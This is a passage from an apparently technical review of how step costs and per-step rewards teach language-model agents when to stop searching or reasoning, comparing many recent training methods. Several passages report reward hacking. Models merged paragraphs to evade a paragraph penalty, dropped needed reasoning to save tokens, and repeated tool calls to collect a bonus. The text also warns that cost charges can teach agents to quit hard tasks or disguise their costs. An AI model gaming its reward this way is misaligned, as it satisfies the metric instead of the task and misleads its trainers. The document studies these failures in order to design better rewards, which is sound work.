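The actual gain can still be negative. Suppose the model gives McComb a probability of 0.80 and Houston 0.20, an entropy of 0.72 bits. A search raises McComb to 0.95 two times in three and leaves the two cities equally likely one time in three. The expected gain is 0.20 bits, but in the second case the entropy rises to 1 bit and the gain is −0.28 bits. Hu and colleagues attribute negative gains to language models' imperfect reasoning and welcome them as a penalty for confusing searches. But as the example shows,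 an ideal reasoner also gets them when a search turns up a good reason for doubt. These penalties average out over many runs, but a single one is poor evidence that the search was a mistake.

Entropy also falls when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer, which is a worse problem. A page about Beyoncé's perfumes could make the model certain that the answer is Houston and produce a large reward. Hu and colleagues therefore trained on the probability of the correct group instead. The two measures agree on average if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers it assigns 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Both measures require the same amount of sampling.

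Another option is to train a separate scoring model on known answers and then use it where answers are unknown. Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Lifted State Policy Optimization*, do this for a model that revises its own written solutions to problems in mathematics, science, code and logic. (It uses no tools, so a step here is a revision.) Their scoring model, fitted on answers that a checker had marked right or wrong and then frozen, gives each draft an error score E, which they call energy. A revision earns

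r = E(before) − E(after) − λ_edit × size of the edit − λ_step

and stopping earns zero. Apart from the extra charge for edits, this is the per-step net reward with a fall in error in place of a rise in the chance of success.

Zhuang and colleagues prove that stopping is at least as good as continuing if no revision on any possible continuation would lower the score by more than its own edit and step costs. This condition closely resembles the one that Hay and colleagues found for the short-sighted rule. A program can't check it for a language model, because it covers every possible later draft. Stopping can also be right when the condition fails. Meeting the condition doesn't show that the draft is correct, because it concerns only the score. The proof leaves out a further penalty used in training, which keeps the policy close to its starting point and can change the best choice.

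They also show that if the score is off by at most ε at every draft, the total reward of a run is off by at most 2ε, because only the first and last scores remain in the sum. Single decisions are more sensitive to error. The penalty per step in their main experiment was 0.01, so errors of 0.005 in each of two scores can add up to the whole penalty. They chose 0.01 because it gave the best validation accuracy. It doesn't correspond to one percentage point of success, since the score has no natural scale. The fitting procedure mainly teaches the scoring model to rank good drafts above bad ones, but subtracting a penalty also requires the size of the difference between scores to be right.

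Even the ranking is imperfect. On the kinds of task used for fitting, the score ranked a correct draft above an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On benchmarks kept out of the fitting, this fell to 70%. When Zhuang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the score, their 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.3% with random noise added, and to 68.6% with the scores shuffled or flipped.

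In one control, they added up the same net rewards and gave the total at the end of the run. This left the best policy unchanged but lowered accuracy by about two points, to 69.7%, so giving the rewards at each step helped training. During training, stopping rose from 13% to 37% of actions, and the share of runs that reached the limit of six revisions fell from 21% to 6%. These figures describe only the training phase, because the final model writes its answer in one pass and has no stop action.

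One could also ask a language model how much another step would help. Ning and colleagues had a model read each saved history and forecast two probabilities of success, one for answering now and one for continuing to search. The difference between the forecasts predicted the measured gain less accurately than a single constant for all questions, with a mean squared error of 0.077 against 0.046. Correcting the forecasts with data from earlier questions reduced the error to about that of the constant, but no lower.

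In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) rate what a search has already returned by a weighted average of its novelty, relative to what the agent has read, and its effectiveness for the task. During training, they use this rating to trigger messages that tell the agent to stop or continue, and then phase the messages out. The average accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter model was 41.1% with this control over when to stop and 38.0% without it. The novelty term can mislead because a page may be new to the agent but irrelevant to the question.

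Answer-now branches can also be used when the correct answer is unknown, because the program can check whether the answers agree. Ning and colleagues tried a rule that generates two answers, accepts them if they match and searches otherwise. The answers matched in 65% of cases, and the rule saved 3,451 tokens compared with always searching. But the two trial answers used 2,210 tokens, so the net saving was 1,241, and success fell by 1.87 points. With a penalty of 0.5 points per thousand tokens, the saving is worth 0.62 points, so the rule lost 1.25 points overall.

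### Does the benefit or the cost matter more?

Ning and colleagues also use that price, which corresponds to paying $1 per million tokens and valuing a correct answer at $0.20, to compare the benefit and cost in the net reward. On 1,632 test questions, allowing the agent to search raised its success rate by 5.7 percentage points on average. On a small development set, searching used about 7,000 extra tokens, equivalent to 3.5 points at this price. The average benefit of searching therefore exceeds its cost, but the true gain varies greatly between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points.

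They gave selection rules either the average gain or an estimate for the particular question, and did the same for token cost. They made the question-specific estimates from two runs of each branch and tested the choices on two other runs. Using question-specific gains improved utility by 2.48 points over the best constant choice (95% interval 1.28 to 3.52). Using question-specific costs improved it by 0.68 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.64 to 1.73). Using both improved it by 2.49 points, so question-specific costs added practically nothing to question-specific gains.

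For a per-step reward, this suggests putting most of the effort into estimating the benefit and using an average cost for each search. The reward still needs a cost term. When Ning and colleagues set the cost to zero, the same selection did no better than always searching, because knowing the gain helped by allowing the agent to skip searches that weren't worth their tokens. The result also comes from one kind of action with fairly similar costs. Knowing the cost of each action would matter much more for an agent that chooses between a quick lookup and an hour of computation.

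The rules in this comparison had access to graded answers, which a working agent doesn't have. None of the predictors that Ning and colleagues fitted explained as much as 2% of the variation in gain. With 1,100 training questions from the same model and search engine, the best explained 0.7%, with an interval from −1.8% to 3.1%. The corrected forecasts did predict which questions the model would get right, but almost all of that improvement came from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. These predictors were simple regressions on forecasts and text features, and a trained language model may do better, but a policy has to learn to predict the gain in order to stop at the right time.

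### How many samples does the sign need?

Sampling noise makes a step's benefit harder to measure. With four answers per branch and a success rate of 70% in both, the measured gain has a standard error of 32 points, which is larger than the true spread in gains between questions. Ning and colleagues could correct for this noise across hundreds of questions, but a reward for a single step can't be corrected that way.

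Take the third step in the earlier example, which raises the chance of success from 0.72 to 0.76 at a price of 0.05. Its net reward is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. With n answers before the step and n after it, the standard error of the measured gain is

√[(0.72 × 0.28 + 0.76 × 0.24) / n] = √(0.384 / n)

The standard error must be 0.005 for the net reward to lie two standard errors below zero, which gives n = 0.384 / 0.005² = 15,360.

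| Answers at each point | Standard error | Chance that the sign is right |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.18 | about 50% |
| 100 | 0.062 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 70% |
| 15,360 | 0.005 | 98% |

At 1,100 tokens per answer, determining whether this one reward is positive or negative would take about 34 million tokens. Steps further from break-even need far fewer answers. The first step, with a net reward of +0.15, needs about 86 at each point, and the second, with +0.07, needs about 360. The signs that are hardest to determine also matter least, since taking the third step by mistake loses only 0.01.

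The estimated benefit of a step doesn't need to have the right sign every time, because training averages over many runs. If every run has four answers at each point, about 3,840 comparable steps provide as much information as the 15,360 answers. But with a single answer at each point, the branches are no more precise than the outcomes of whole runs that stopped there. The per-step reward then credits the right step but is very noisy.

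Reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model avoids sampling noise, because the same model and text always give the same number. But that number can still be biased. If the measured benefit of the third step is 0.02 too high, a net loss of 0.01 becomes a net gain of 0.01, and training will reward the extra step no matter how many runs it includes.

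## How should each step be charged for?

The examples so far used an assumed cost of 0.05 per step. To set this value, a designer has to decide what to count as a cost, how to convert it into units of success, and which runs to apply it to. A bad choice can teach an agent to give up on hard tasks or to disguise the costs it incurs.

### Calls, tokens, seconds or money

Tool calls and tokens are the easiest to charge for, because a program can count both from the transcript. Users usually care more about time and money, so these counts have to be converted. In *Cost-Aware Retrieval-Augmentation Reasoning Models with Adaptive Retrieval Depth*, Hashemi, Rühle and Rajmohan (2025) measured the time per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. The model took 0.0568 milliseconds to read a token and 0.4098 milliseconds to write one, about seven times as long.

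A search with a 50-token query and 500 tokens of results uses 550 tokens, more than four times as many as 120 tokens of further reasoning. But each takes the model about 49 milliseconds, not counting the search engine's response time. Charging per token therefore penalises the search more than the reasoning, charging for the model's time penalises them about equally, and charging per call penalises only the search.

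Some costs arise outside the model. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their remaining budget, separates the tokens an agent uses from the money, time and stock that its actions commit. An agent can write a $100,000 purchase order in a few dozen tokens, so charging only for tokens would leave out nearly all of the cost.

### When the model changes the unit

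A model can also reduce the number of units it is charged for without doing less work. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematical reasoning models that use no tools, and penalized them for paragraphs as a rough proxy for logical steps. For each problem, the program samples four answers and finds the fewest paragraphs in any correct one. It then lowers the reward by 0.01 for every paragraph beyond that number.

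At first, the models dropped unnecessary paragraphs. Later they merged several logical steps into one long paragraph, so the paragraph count kept falling while the total length levelled off. Wu and colleagues therefore end training when the total length stops falling. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,353 tokens on the MATH500 benchmark instead of 4,053, with accuracy almost unchanged at 92.0%. On the harder AIME 2024 benchmark, it used 70% fewer tokens and solved one fewer of the thirty problems.

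An agent penalized for each call could do something similar by joining five shell commands into one line. This saves resources if each call has a large fixed overhead, but otherwise it lowers the penalty without reducing the work.

A charge per token is harder to evade than a charge per paragraph, because merging paragraphs doesn't save tokens. However, when Wu and colleagues charged for tokens instead of paragraphs, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 64.2%. They charged 0.001 per token, which was more than the paragraph charge for any paragraph longer than ten tokens, so the two charges differed in size as well as in unit. They also trained a model with an earlier method that penalises tokens beyond the shortest correct answer. After more than 600 updates, the model saved tokens by writing no reasoning before its answers, but it needed some of that reasoning, and its accuracy had deteriorated.

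### Which runs should pay?

Suppose an agent faces three tasks. On the easy one, its chance of success is 0.90 with no steps, 0.96 after one and 0.98 after two. On the hard one, its chance is zero before the eighth step and 0.70 after it. The third is unsolvable. The table gives the expected return under a penalty of 0.05 per step and under a discount factor of 0.95. Stopping at once on the hard or unsolvable task returns zero in both cases.

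| Charge | Easy, after 0 / 1 / 2 steps | Hard, after 8 steps | Unsolvable, after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fixed price on every run | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Fixed price on successful runs only | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Only steps beyond the shortest successful run | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Discount per step | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.46 | 0 |

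On the easy task, one step is best under all four charges, but the charges differ on the other two tasks. If the price doubles to 0.10, charging every run a fixed price per step gives the hard task a return of −0.10, so the agent should give up at once. Charging only successful runs still gives a return of +0.14. If a step really costs 0.10, giving up is correct, because eight steps cost more than a 0.70 chance of success is worth.

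The fixed per-step charge on every run is also the only charge in the table that gives the agent a reason to abandon the unsolvable task. But early in training a hard task looks unsolvable too, because every run in the group fails, and the run that quit first gets the highest score. An agent that learns to quit after two steps will never reach the eighth step, where it could have succeeded.

A smaller per-step penalty doesn't necessarily help. If four failed runs took 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps, their GRPO advantages after division by the standard deviation are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.0005, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The same happens when every run succeeds, but in that case the pressure towards shorter runs is usually welcome.

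Hashemi and colleagues use two versions of their charge. For PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value estimate instead of a group average, the final reward is in effect

max(ε · r, r − α · cost)

where r is the outcome reward. A wrong answer earns zero whatever it cost. A correct one never earns less than ε, so once the cost has pushed the reward down to that level, further steps are free.

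For GRPO, they normalise cost separately from correctness, dividing each by its own spread within the group. The weight on cost relative to correctness then varies by question, and equals α times the spread of the rewards divided by the spread of the costs. Each token is therefore penalised less on questions where runs differ greatly in length. They argue that separate normalisation avoids over-penalising complex questions because it compares a run only with others on the same question, but ordinary GRPO already makes that comparison. If every run fails, this version still favours the failed run with the lowest cost.

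They applied these charges to an extension of the *Search-R1* agent that can ask for more documents per query. They report 16–20% lower latency and about 5% higher exact-match accuracy on average, though some of the improvement may come from the added ability to ask for more documents.

### A flat charge in a small simulation

Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools*, a solo student project for the Stanford course CS224R in 2025, tests a fixed penalty in a setting where the benefit of each call is known. The agent is a network with about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. It can think, calculate, retrieve or answer, and its tasks are arithmetic, looking up a fact, or a mixture that needs both tools. Without the right tool, it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. With the right tool, it almost always succeeds.

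The project compares three rewards. All of them give 1 for a correct answer and subtract 0.01 per step. The second also subtracts 0.05 for each tool call. The third instead adds 0.10 for each call to a tool that suits the task and subtracts 0.05 for each call to one that doesn't.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per task | Accuracy minus 0.1 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 99.7% | 1.32 | 0.865 |
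| Outcome with charge per call | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.885 |
| Outcome with bonus for useful calls | 98.0% | 8.1 | 0.171 |

Under the outcome reward, the agent makes 1.32 calls, close to the 1.30 made by a policy that always picks exactly the right tools, so it hardly ever repeats a call. Srinivasan nevertheless describes the 1.32 calls as overuse, because the agent uses tools even on easy tasks. The penalty of 0.01 per step probably explains why repetition is rare, and a pure outcome reward would have given the agent less incentive to avoid it.

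The bonus failed because the agent could collect it again for the same call. Each repetition earned 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 without improving the answer, and the agent continued almost to the ten-step cap. The per-step net reward doesn't have this flaw if the program measures benefit accurately, because a repeated call adds nothing to the chance of success and so receives only the step penalty.

Srinivasan also varied the charge per call. The stopping rule predicts the results, since a call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than the charge plus 0.01. About 30% of the test tasks are mixed, and on these the gain must be large enough to justify two calls. The table compares the average number of calls with this prediction, which uses the proportion of mixed tasks implied by the first row.

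| Charge per call | Easy: observed (predicted) | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 (0.73) | 1.30 (1.30) | 1.29 (1.29) |
| 0.10 | 0 (0) | 1.29 (1.30) | 1.29 (1.29) |
| 0.30 | 0 (0) | 0.71 (0.70) | 1.16 (1.29) |
| 0.50 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.68 (0.71) |
| 1.00 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

A single per-step charge thus produced different behaviour on easy and hard tasks, with no special treatment of either. In a variant where one correct call was both necessary and sufficient, the agent made one call per task at every charge up to 0.50 and none at 1.00. It could not succeed with fewer calls, so the charge did not change its behaviour until it exceeded the value of success.

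These conditions suit a fixed per-step penalty. The network's input includes each task's difficulty, and success is never more than two calls away. A language-model agent has to infer the difficulty and may need to take many steps before it can tell whether they were useful.

### The case against a uniform charge

Tang and colleagues trained their search agent in those harder conditions, and its training collapsed when each search carried a fixed penalty. They also point out that the value of a search changes during training. The share of questions that their agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at update 100 to 24.3% at update 300, so a search that was necessary early on could be wasteful later.

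Their alternative, SAAS, decides what to charge for by running each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled:

- If at least two runs without search are correct, every search costs α.
- If none of the runs without search are correct but at least one with search is, only searches beyond the shortest correct run cost α.
- Otherwise, searches are free.

The charge for searches applies only to fully correct answers. Partly correct ones just receive credit for overlapping words. The agent first trains on answer quality alone, and the program adds the charge when validation performance stops improving.

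On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with SAAS averaged 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. *Search-R1* averaged 41.2% with 1.47 searches, and HiPRAG, which scores individual searches, averaged 43.6% with 1.89. With 7 billion parameters, SAAS averaged 48.7% with 0.97 searches, and HiPRAG averaged 49.8% with 2.19. HiPRAG's extra 1.22 searches are worth the 1.1-percentage-point gain only if the penalty per search is below about 0.009 of the value of a correct answer.

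The 7-billion-parameter model also made fewer redundant searches, 6.3% of the total compared with 18.9% for *Search-R1*. But on questions it could answer from memory, it still searched 45.9% of the time.

The timing of the charge affects accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied their selective charge from the start, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, although it made only slightly fewer searches. When they classified the questions once before training and never updated the labels, accuracy was 42.8%. Their ablations don't include a uniform charge that starts in the second stage, so it is unclear how much of the original collapse came from charging uniformly and how much from charging too early.

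The selective charge has two weaknesses. The shortest correct run may have been a lucky guess, in which case the program charges for searches that a reliable answer needs. Sampling more runs makes such a guess more likely. The program also charges nothing for searches on questions that no run answers correctly, so the agent gets no training in when to give up.

### A price that follows a budget

A company may know how much it can spend on average without knowing what a success is worth. A Lagrange multiplier turns such a spending target into a price. The training program maximises

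reward − λ × (average cost − target)

and raises λ while spending exceeds the target, then lowers it when spending falls below. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, use this method for a customer-service agent in food delivery. They charge λ for costly decisions such as offering compensation, not for every turn of the conversation. Simple adjustments of λ tend to overshoot, so they set it with a PID controller, which responds to the current gap from the target, the accumulated past gaps and the latest change.

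λ is the same for all tasks at any given moment, so charging it for every step would create the same incentives as the fixed price in the table. But λ depends on the mix of tasks. If the agent spends heavily on unsolvable tasks, average spending rises, which raises λ for solvable tasks too. If average spending stays below the target, λ can fall to zero, and there is then no charge for needless steps. The method therefore enforces a spending limit well, but λ needn't match what a step is worth.

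*Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) describes a controller that sends mathematics problems to several language models, each with a limited allowance. For one set of models, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 80.5% with multipliers and 56.5% without them. Without multipliers, the controller sent every problem to the strongest model. Once that model's allowance ran out, the evaluation automatically sent requests to the next-best model, so the controller did not determine which problems the strongest model handled.

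### A discount as a price

A discount reduces the expected success by a percentage at each step instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, work out how long an agent should think before its next action under such a discount. Their system, StreamStop, can stop the reasoning at regular checkpoints. It earns a reward of γ^t if it stops at checkpoint t and the model then chooses the same action as it would after its full reasoning, and zero otherwise.

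Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the probabilities of agreement at an earlier checkpoint t₁ and a later one t₂. Waiting is at least as good if γ^t₂ ρ₂ ≥ γ^t₁ ρ₁. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ

The discount factor therefore sets the minimum gain in log agreement per checkpoint that justifies waiting. At γ = 0.99, agreement has to rise by about 1% of its current value at each checkpoint. To justify ten more checkpoints, it must rise from 0.50 to at least 0.553, or from 0.90 to at least 0.995. A fixed penalty per checkpoint would require the same absolute rise in both cases.

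StreamStop leaves the language model unchanged. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model reads the reasoning as it appears, and a small trained component decides when to cut it off. Because Oh and Lee recorded which action the agent would take at each checkpoint, they could calculate the expected return over all possible stopping points exactly instead of sampling them. The component takes γ as an input, so users can change the trade-off without retraining.

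StreamStop was tested on ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the success rate and the reasoning tokens per episode for full reasoning, StreamStop at γ = 0.99, and the most successful of six fixed token budgets.

| Environment and model | Full reasoning | StreamStop | Best fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0%, 5,945 | 42.8%, 3,464 | 39.0%, 3,348 |
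| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5%, 5,374 | 36.3%, 3,263 | 32.5%, 1,599 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1%, 45,380 | 49.2%, 21,665 | 50.1%, 12,562 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1%, 10,980 | 46.1%, 8,977 | 45.4%, 6,500 |

The first row is the best evidence for adaptive stopping, because StreamStop and the fixed budget used similar numbers of tokens. In the third row, the fixed budget used 42% fewer tokens than StreamStop and did about as well. Success rates there varied by several points between repeated evaluations, so the small difference in success means little.

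Agreement with the action chosen after full reasoning is also an imperfect substitute for success, because that action may be wrong. Oh and Lee reduced this risk by training only on successful episodes. Their objective contains no unsolvable cases, because full reasoning agrees with itself by definition.

### Charging for an investment

The timing of a charge can matter as much as its size. One test environment in *BAGEN* simulates a supply chain, in which an agent orders goods, ships them to a warehouse and supplies retailers. Lin and colleagues reward each step with its operating profit, minus penalties for unmet demand, overfilled stores and negative cash. They leave the costs of production, shipping and borrowing out of the reward, although these do reduce the agent's cash. An order pays off only four to six steps later, and they argue, without experimental evidence, that charging for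 it at once would reduce the task to nearly short-sighted control.

Suppose an order costs $100,000 and brings in $160,000 five steps later. A one-step check rejects it, as it would any step whose benefit only comes later, and the agent learns about the $60,000 gain in training only if it places such orders often enough. Discounting can also make the order look like a loss. At γ = 0.90, the $160,000 is worth only about $94,000 when the order is placed, which is less than the order costs.

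Leaving the cost out creates the opposite error. An order that costs $100,000 and brings in $70,000 then looks profitable, as long as the agent doesn't run short of cash.

An accountant would avoid both errors by recording the goods as an asset worth what they cost. The order then earns zero, and the sale earns $160,000 − $100,000 = $60,000. If the program writes off unsold goods at the end, this method is a case of the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues studied, so it leaves the best policy unchanged when rewards aren't discounted. A coding agent that spends ten steps reproducing a bug is also working toward a later benefit, but a reproduced bug has no purchase price that the program could record as its value.

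## How does training turn the reward into a decision to stop?

Once a program can measure what a step adds and charge for it, training still has to change how often the model stops. The first few words that the model writes at a step usually settle whether it stops. Let p be the probability of the stop action at some point in a run. Training adjusts a score z behind it, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z). After a sampled run, a policy-gradient update changes z by

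learning rate × advantage × (1 − p), if the run stopped at that point

−learning rate × advantage × p, if the run continued

Stopping becomes more likely if a stop had a positive advantage or if continuing had a negative one. (In a real model the same parameters serve every point in every run, so each update also shifts decisions elsewhere.)

### One update, two ways of giving credit

Take the earlier question on which the chance of success is 0.40 without any steps and 0.60, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77 after one to four, at a price of 0.05 per step. Suppose the model stops half the time after its second step and otherwise takes two more. A group of four runs might look like this:

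| Run | Steps | Answer | Return after charges | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | right | 0.90 | +0.51 |
| B | 4 | right | 0.80 | +0.41 |
| C | 2 | wrong | −0.10 | −0.49 |
| D | 1 | wrong | −0.05 | −0.44 |

Runs A, B and C all reached the choice between stopping and continuing after step two. With a single score per run, A raises z by 0.26, C lowers it by 0.24, and B, which continued and succeeded, lowers it by another 0.21. At a learning rate of 1 (far higher than in practice), the stop probability falls from 50% to 45%.

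This update moves the model in the wrong direction, because stopping after two steps earns an average reward of 0.62, while going on to four earns 0.57. Answers given after two steps are right 72% of the time, but run C's happened to be wrong, so the update made stopping there less likely. Over enough groups, this kind of bad luck averages out.

With step-level returns, training scores each decision by only the rewards that follow it, minus the return the model could expect at that point. After step two, stopping gives a return of zero and taking both further steps gives −0.01 − 0.04 = −0.05. The model does each half the time, so its expected return is −0.025. Stopping scores 0.025 above that in both run A and the unlucky run C, and continuing scores 0.025 below it. All three runs now push z upwards, but the stop probability rises only to 51% because the two returns differ by so little.

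This calculation assumes that the program has the exact chances of success. If it has only estimates, the stop action needs the correction described earlier, which is the actual outcome minus the estimate. A then gets +0.28 for stopping and C gets −0.72, so luck affects their rewards again. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off except better estimates.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes its estimates from a critic, a network that learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. A step's immediate credit is the critic's prediction after it minus the prediction before it, and the final answer gets the actual reward minus the last prediction. Each step also receives a share of the credit of later steps, but there is no penalty for taking a step. During one search agent's training, differences between steps accounted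 for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within the median run. Differences between words inside a step accounted for much less, which supports treating the step as the unit for credit.

A critic's prediction accounts for what the current model would usually go on to do, so it differs from the chance that an answer given now would be correct. A search that is useless by itself but prepares a good one therefore needn't lose credit. Training also compares a stop with how the run would normally have turned out, which is the comparison needed to decide whether to stop. But the critic has to learn how runs normally turn out from those that continued.

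### The missing comparison

Run A ended after two steps, so nobody knows what a third search would have returned. Other runs of the same question have to supply that information, and whether they do depends on how often the model currently stops. If it stops at a given point only 1% of the time, about 95% of groups of five runs will contain no stop there. If it stops half the time at every opportunity, only one run in 256 gets through eight steps, so few runs would show the benefit on a task where the eighth step is the one that helps. A run that a cap cuts off contains no stop action to credit.

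Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, work out how weak the learning signal becomes. Let S be the probability that a run reaches the point in question, u the value of stopping there and W the expected value of continuing, both after charges. The part of the expected return that depends on this decision is

S × [p·u + (1 − p)·W]

Differentiating with respect to z gives

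S × p(1 − p) × (u − W)

The model should learn from the last factor, while the other two depend only on its present behaviour. The middle factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999 or p = 0.001, so the same mistake produces an update about 250 times smaller. A model that almost always stops or almost never stops therefore gets almost no correction, even when that behaviour is very bad.

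Branching, used earlier to measure a step's benefit, also supplies the missing half of this comparison. After step two, some copies of the run answer and others continue. All the copies share a history, so luck earlier in the run can't favour either choice. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) does something similar for agents that write code over several rounds. It cuts recorded runs into partial ones and samples several next programs from each. But it scores every program immediately, which would be as short-sighted for a stopping decision as the one-step rule.

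Finding the value of continuing takes more work than finding the value of stopping, which requires only one answer. The model has to run real searches or commands in an environment that the program can restore, and the result depends on how well the model chooses when to stop later.

Forcing some early stops during training takes less compute. Suppose the harness forces an answer on 10% of visits to a point where the model would stop only 1% of the time. Training can't count these as the model's own choices, so the standard correction gives each stop there a weight of about 0.09. This makes the update less noisy, but the average update stays as small as before because the factor p(1 − p) hasn't changed. Forced answers are more useful as data for estimating the value of stopping, or as labels for supervised training.

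### Pairs of nearly identical histories

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) derives labels from forced answers. Its main task is medical diagnosis in simulated conversations. One model asks the questions, another gives the diagnosis, and a third, with 3 billion parameters, reads the conversation after every reply and decides whether to stop. Only the third model learns from the stopping data.

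To label the training conversations, Liu and colleagues cut each one off after every question and had the diagnosing model answer 50 times at each cut. When a single question raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they used the conversation up to that point as an example of when to stop. They paired it with an example labeled "continue", for which GPT-4o rewrote the last question until the success rate was below 30%.

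A simplified pair of examples on the *CaRT* project page starts with a patient who has chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling. In one version, the doctor asks about stress, and the patient describes episodes of a racing heart and an intense fear of dying. This points to a panic attack, so the model should stop asking questions. In the other version, the doctor asks about respiratory disease in the family, the patient reports none, and the model should keep asking questions.

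Both conversations in a pair have the same length, so length can't explain the difference in label. Ordinary fine-tuning, on conversations sampled without such pairs, taught the model to use length to decide when to stop. In three example conversations that Liu and colleagues plotted, the model's tendency to stop rose as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. After training on pairs, its tendency to stop rose sharply at the questions that made the diagnosis possible.

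They also tested whether the models could tell the two halves of new pairs apart, using 102 conversations:

| Model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7% |
| Trained on pairs | 84.9% |
| Trained on pairs with written explanations | 66.3% |

The full method includes the explanations GPT-4o wrote to justify each label, but they lowered this score by almost 19 points. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations improve the model's internal representations. With explanations, a simple classifier fitted to those representations was right on 77% of held-out conversations, compared with 65% without them, but the held-out set was so small that the intervals overlap widely. Liu and colleagues also report that explanations improved stopping in full conversations. I'd put more weight on the pairs, which produced the largest improvement in their ablations.

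On dermatology cases, which the training data didn't cover, the full method still beat asking a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the model with ordinary fine-tuning both did worse than asking a fixed number.

The pairs cover only clear-cut cases. Only 51 of the 261 test conversations had a question that raised success by 50 points. In the rest, the evidence built up gradually or was never enough. Liu and colleagues also added earlier parts of conversations, labelled "continue", until these made up 80% of the data. This partly restores the link between length and stopping that the pairs were meant to break.

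They tried reinforcement learning on top of this, with a reward of +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. The resulting model performed well but tended to have longer conversations. The reward includes neither a penalty for asking another question nor the benefit of asking it. It rewards the model for stopping at 55% even if one more question would raise the success rate to 95%, and for continuing at 45% even if no question could help. Feng and colleagues' sufficiency threshold for tool selection had the same weakness.

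### Predicting outcomes first

A stopping policy has to learn what would happen and what to do about it, and Ni and colleagues separate the two. They study the length of reasoning, mostly on mathematics problems without tools. They keep the reasoning model frozen and add a small network, called a probe, that uses the model's internal activations to determine when to cut the reasoning off.

For training, they let each run finish and also forced an answer after every four blocks of reasoning. The probe learns to predict four things at each of these points:

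- whether an answer now would be correct
- whether the answer at the natural end would be correct
- whether a correct answer will be available at any later point
- whether the answer now matches the one at the natural end

None of these depends on the price of a token. A second stage freezes the probe and fits a simple linear rule to its output, choosing the weights that maximise accuracy minus the charge for tokens. The recorded runs already contain an answer at every possible stopping point, so the program can calculate the expected return of any rule exactly, without new runs. If the price changes, it is enough to refit the rule or shift the threshold.

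The prediction stage avoids the weak signal because its error doesn't depend on the stopping policy. If the probe gives the current answer a 99% chance of being right and the answer is wrong, the error is 0.99, even at a point that the current policy would never reach.

Ni and colleagues trained the same probe without this stage, directly on the final trade-off, from three random starts. One run learned never to stop early, and the other two learned to always stop. With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, never stopping early scores 0.627, always stopping scores 0.181, and the two-stage method scored 0.669.

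Ni and colleagues hadn't tuned the direct version, however, and the weak gradient doesn't make direct training impossible. OS-Pruner, an earlier method that trains a larger network directly, scored 0.671 in the same comparison. When Ni and colleagues started their own direct training from an already trained probe, one run in three came within 0.001 of the two-stage result from the same start. The evidence suggests that direct training can easily get stuck and that separating the stages is one way to prevent this.

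On five mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, the method saved 41% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens with no loss of accuracy, using the setting that performed best on the test questions. When settings were chosen beforehand to lose at most one point of accuracy, the recommended version still saved 41% on Qwen3 with almost no loss, but it lost 3.2 points on OLMo-3-7B.

The probe also transferred to agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where it set how long the model thought before each action, but not when the agent ended the run. In ScienceWorld it cut thinking by 85% without lowering the score.

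### Putting the halt into the policy

Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, train everything in one process. Most of their tasks are control problems, such as moving a simulated robot, and their policies aren't language models, although one text task uses a frozen GPT-2 to encode its input. Before each action, the network refines its internal representation of the situation up to eight times. After each refinement, a small component outputs the probability of halting and acting.

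The algorithm treats the number of refinements and the action as a single choice. If h₁ and h₂ are the halting probabilities after the first and second refinements, the probability of halting after two and then taking action a is

(1 − h₁) × h₂ × probability of a after two refinements

When that choice leads to a better result than expected, the update raises the whole product. This reinforces the action, the decision to continue after one refinement, and the decision to halt after two. All three share one advantage, so a lucky action also reinforces the decision to halt, whether or not halting helped.

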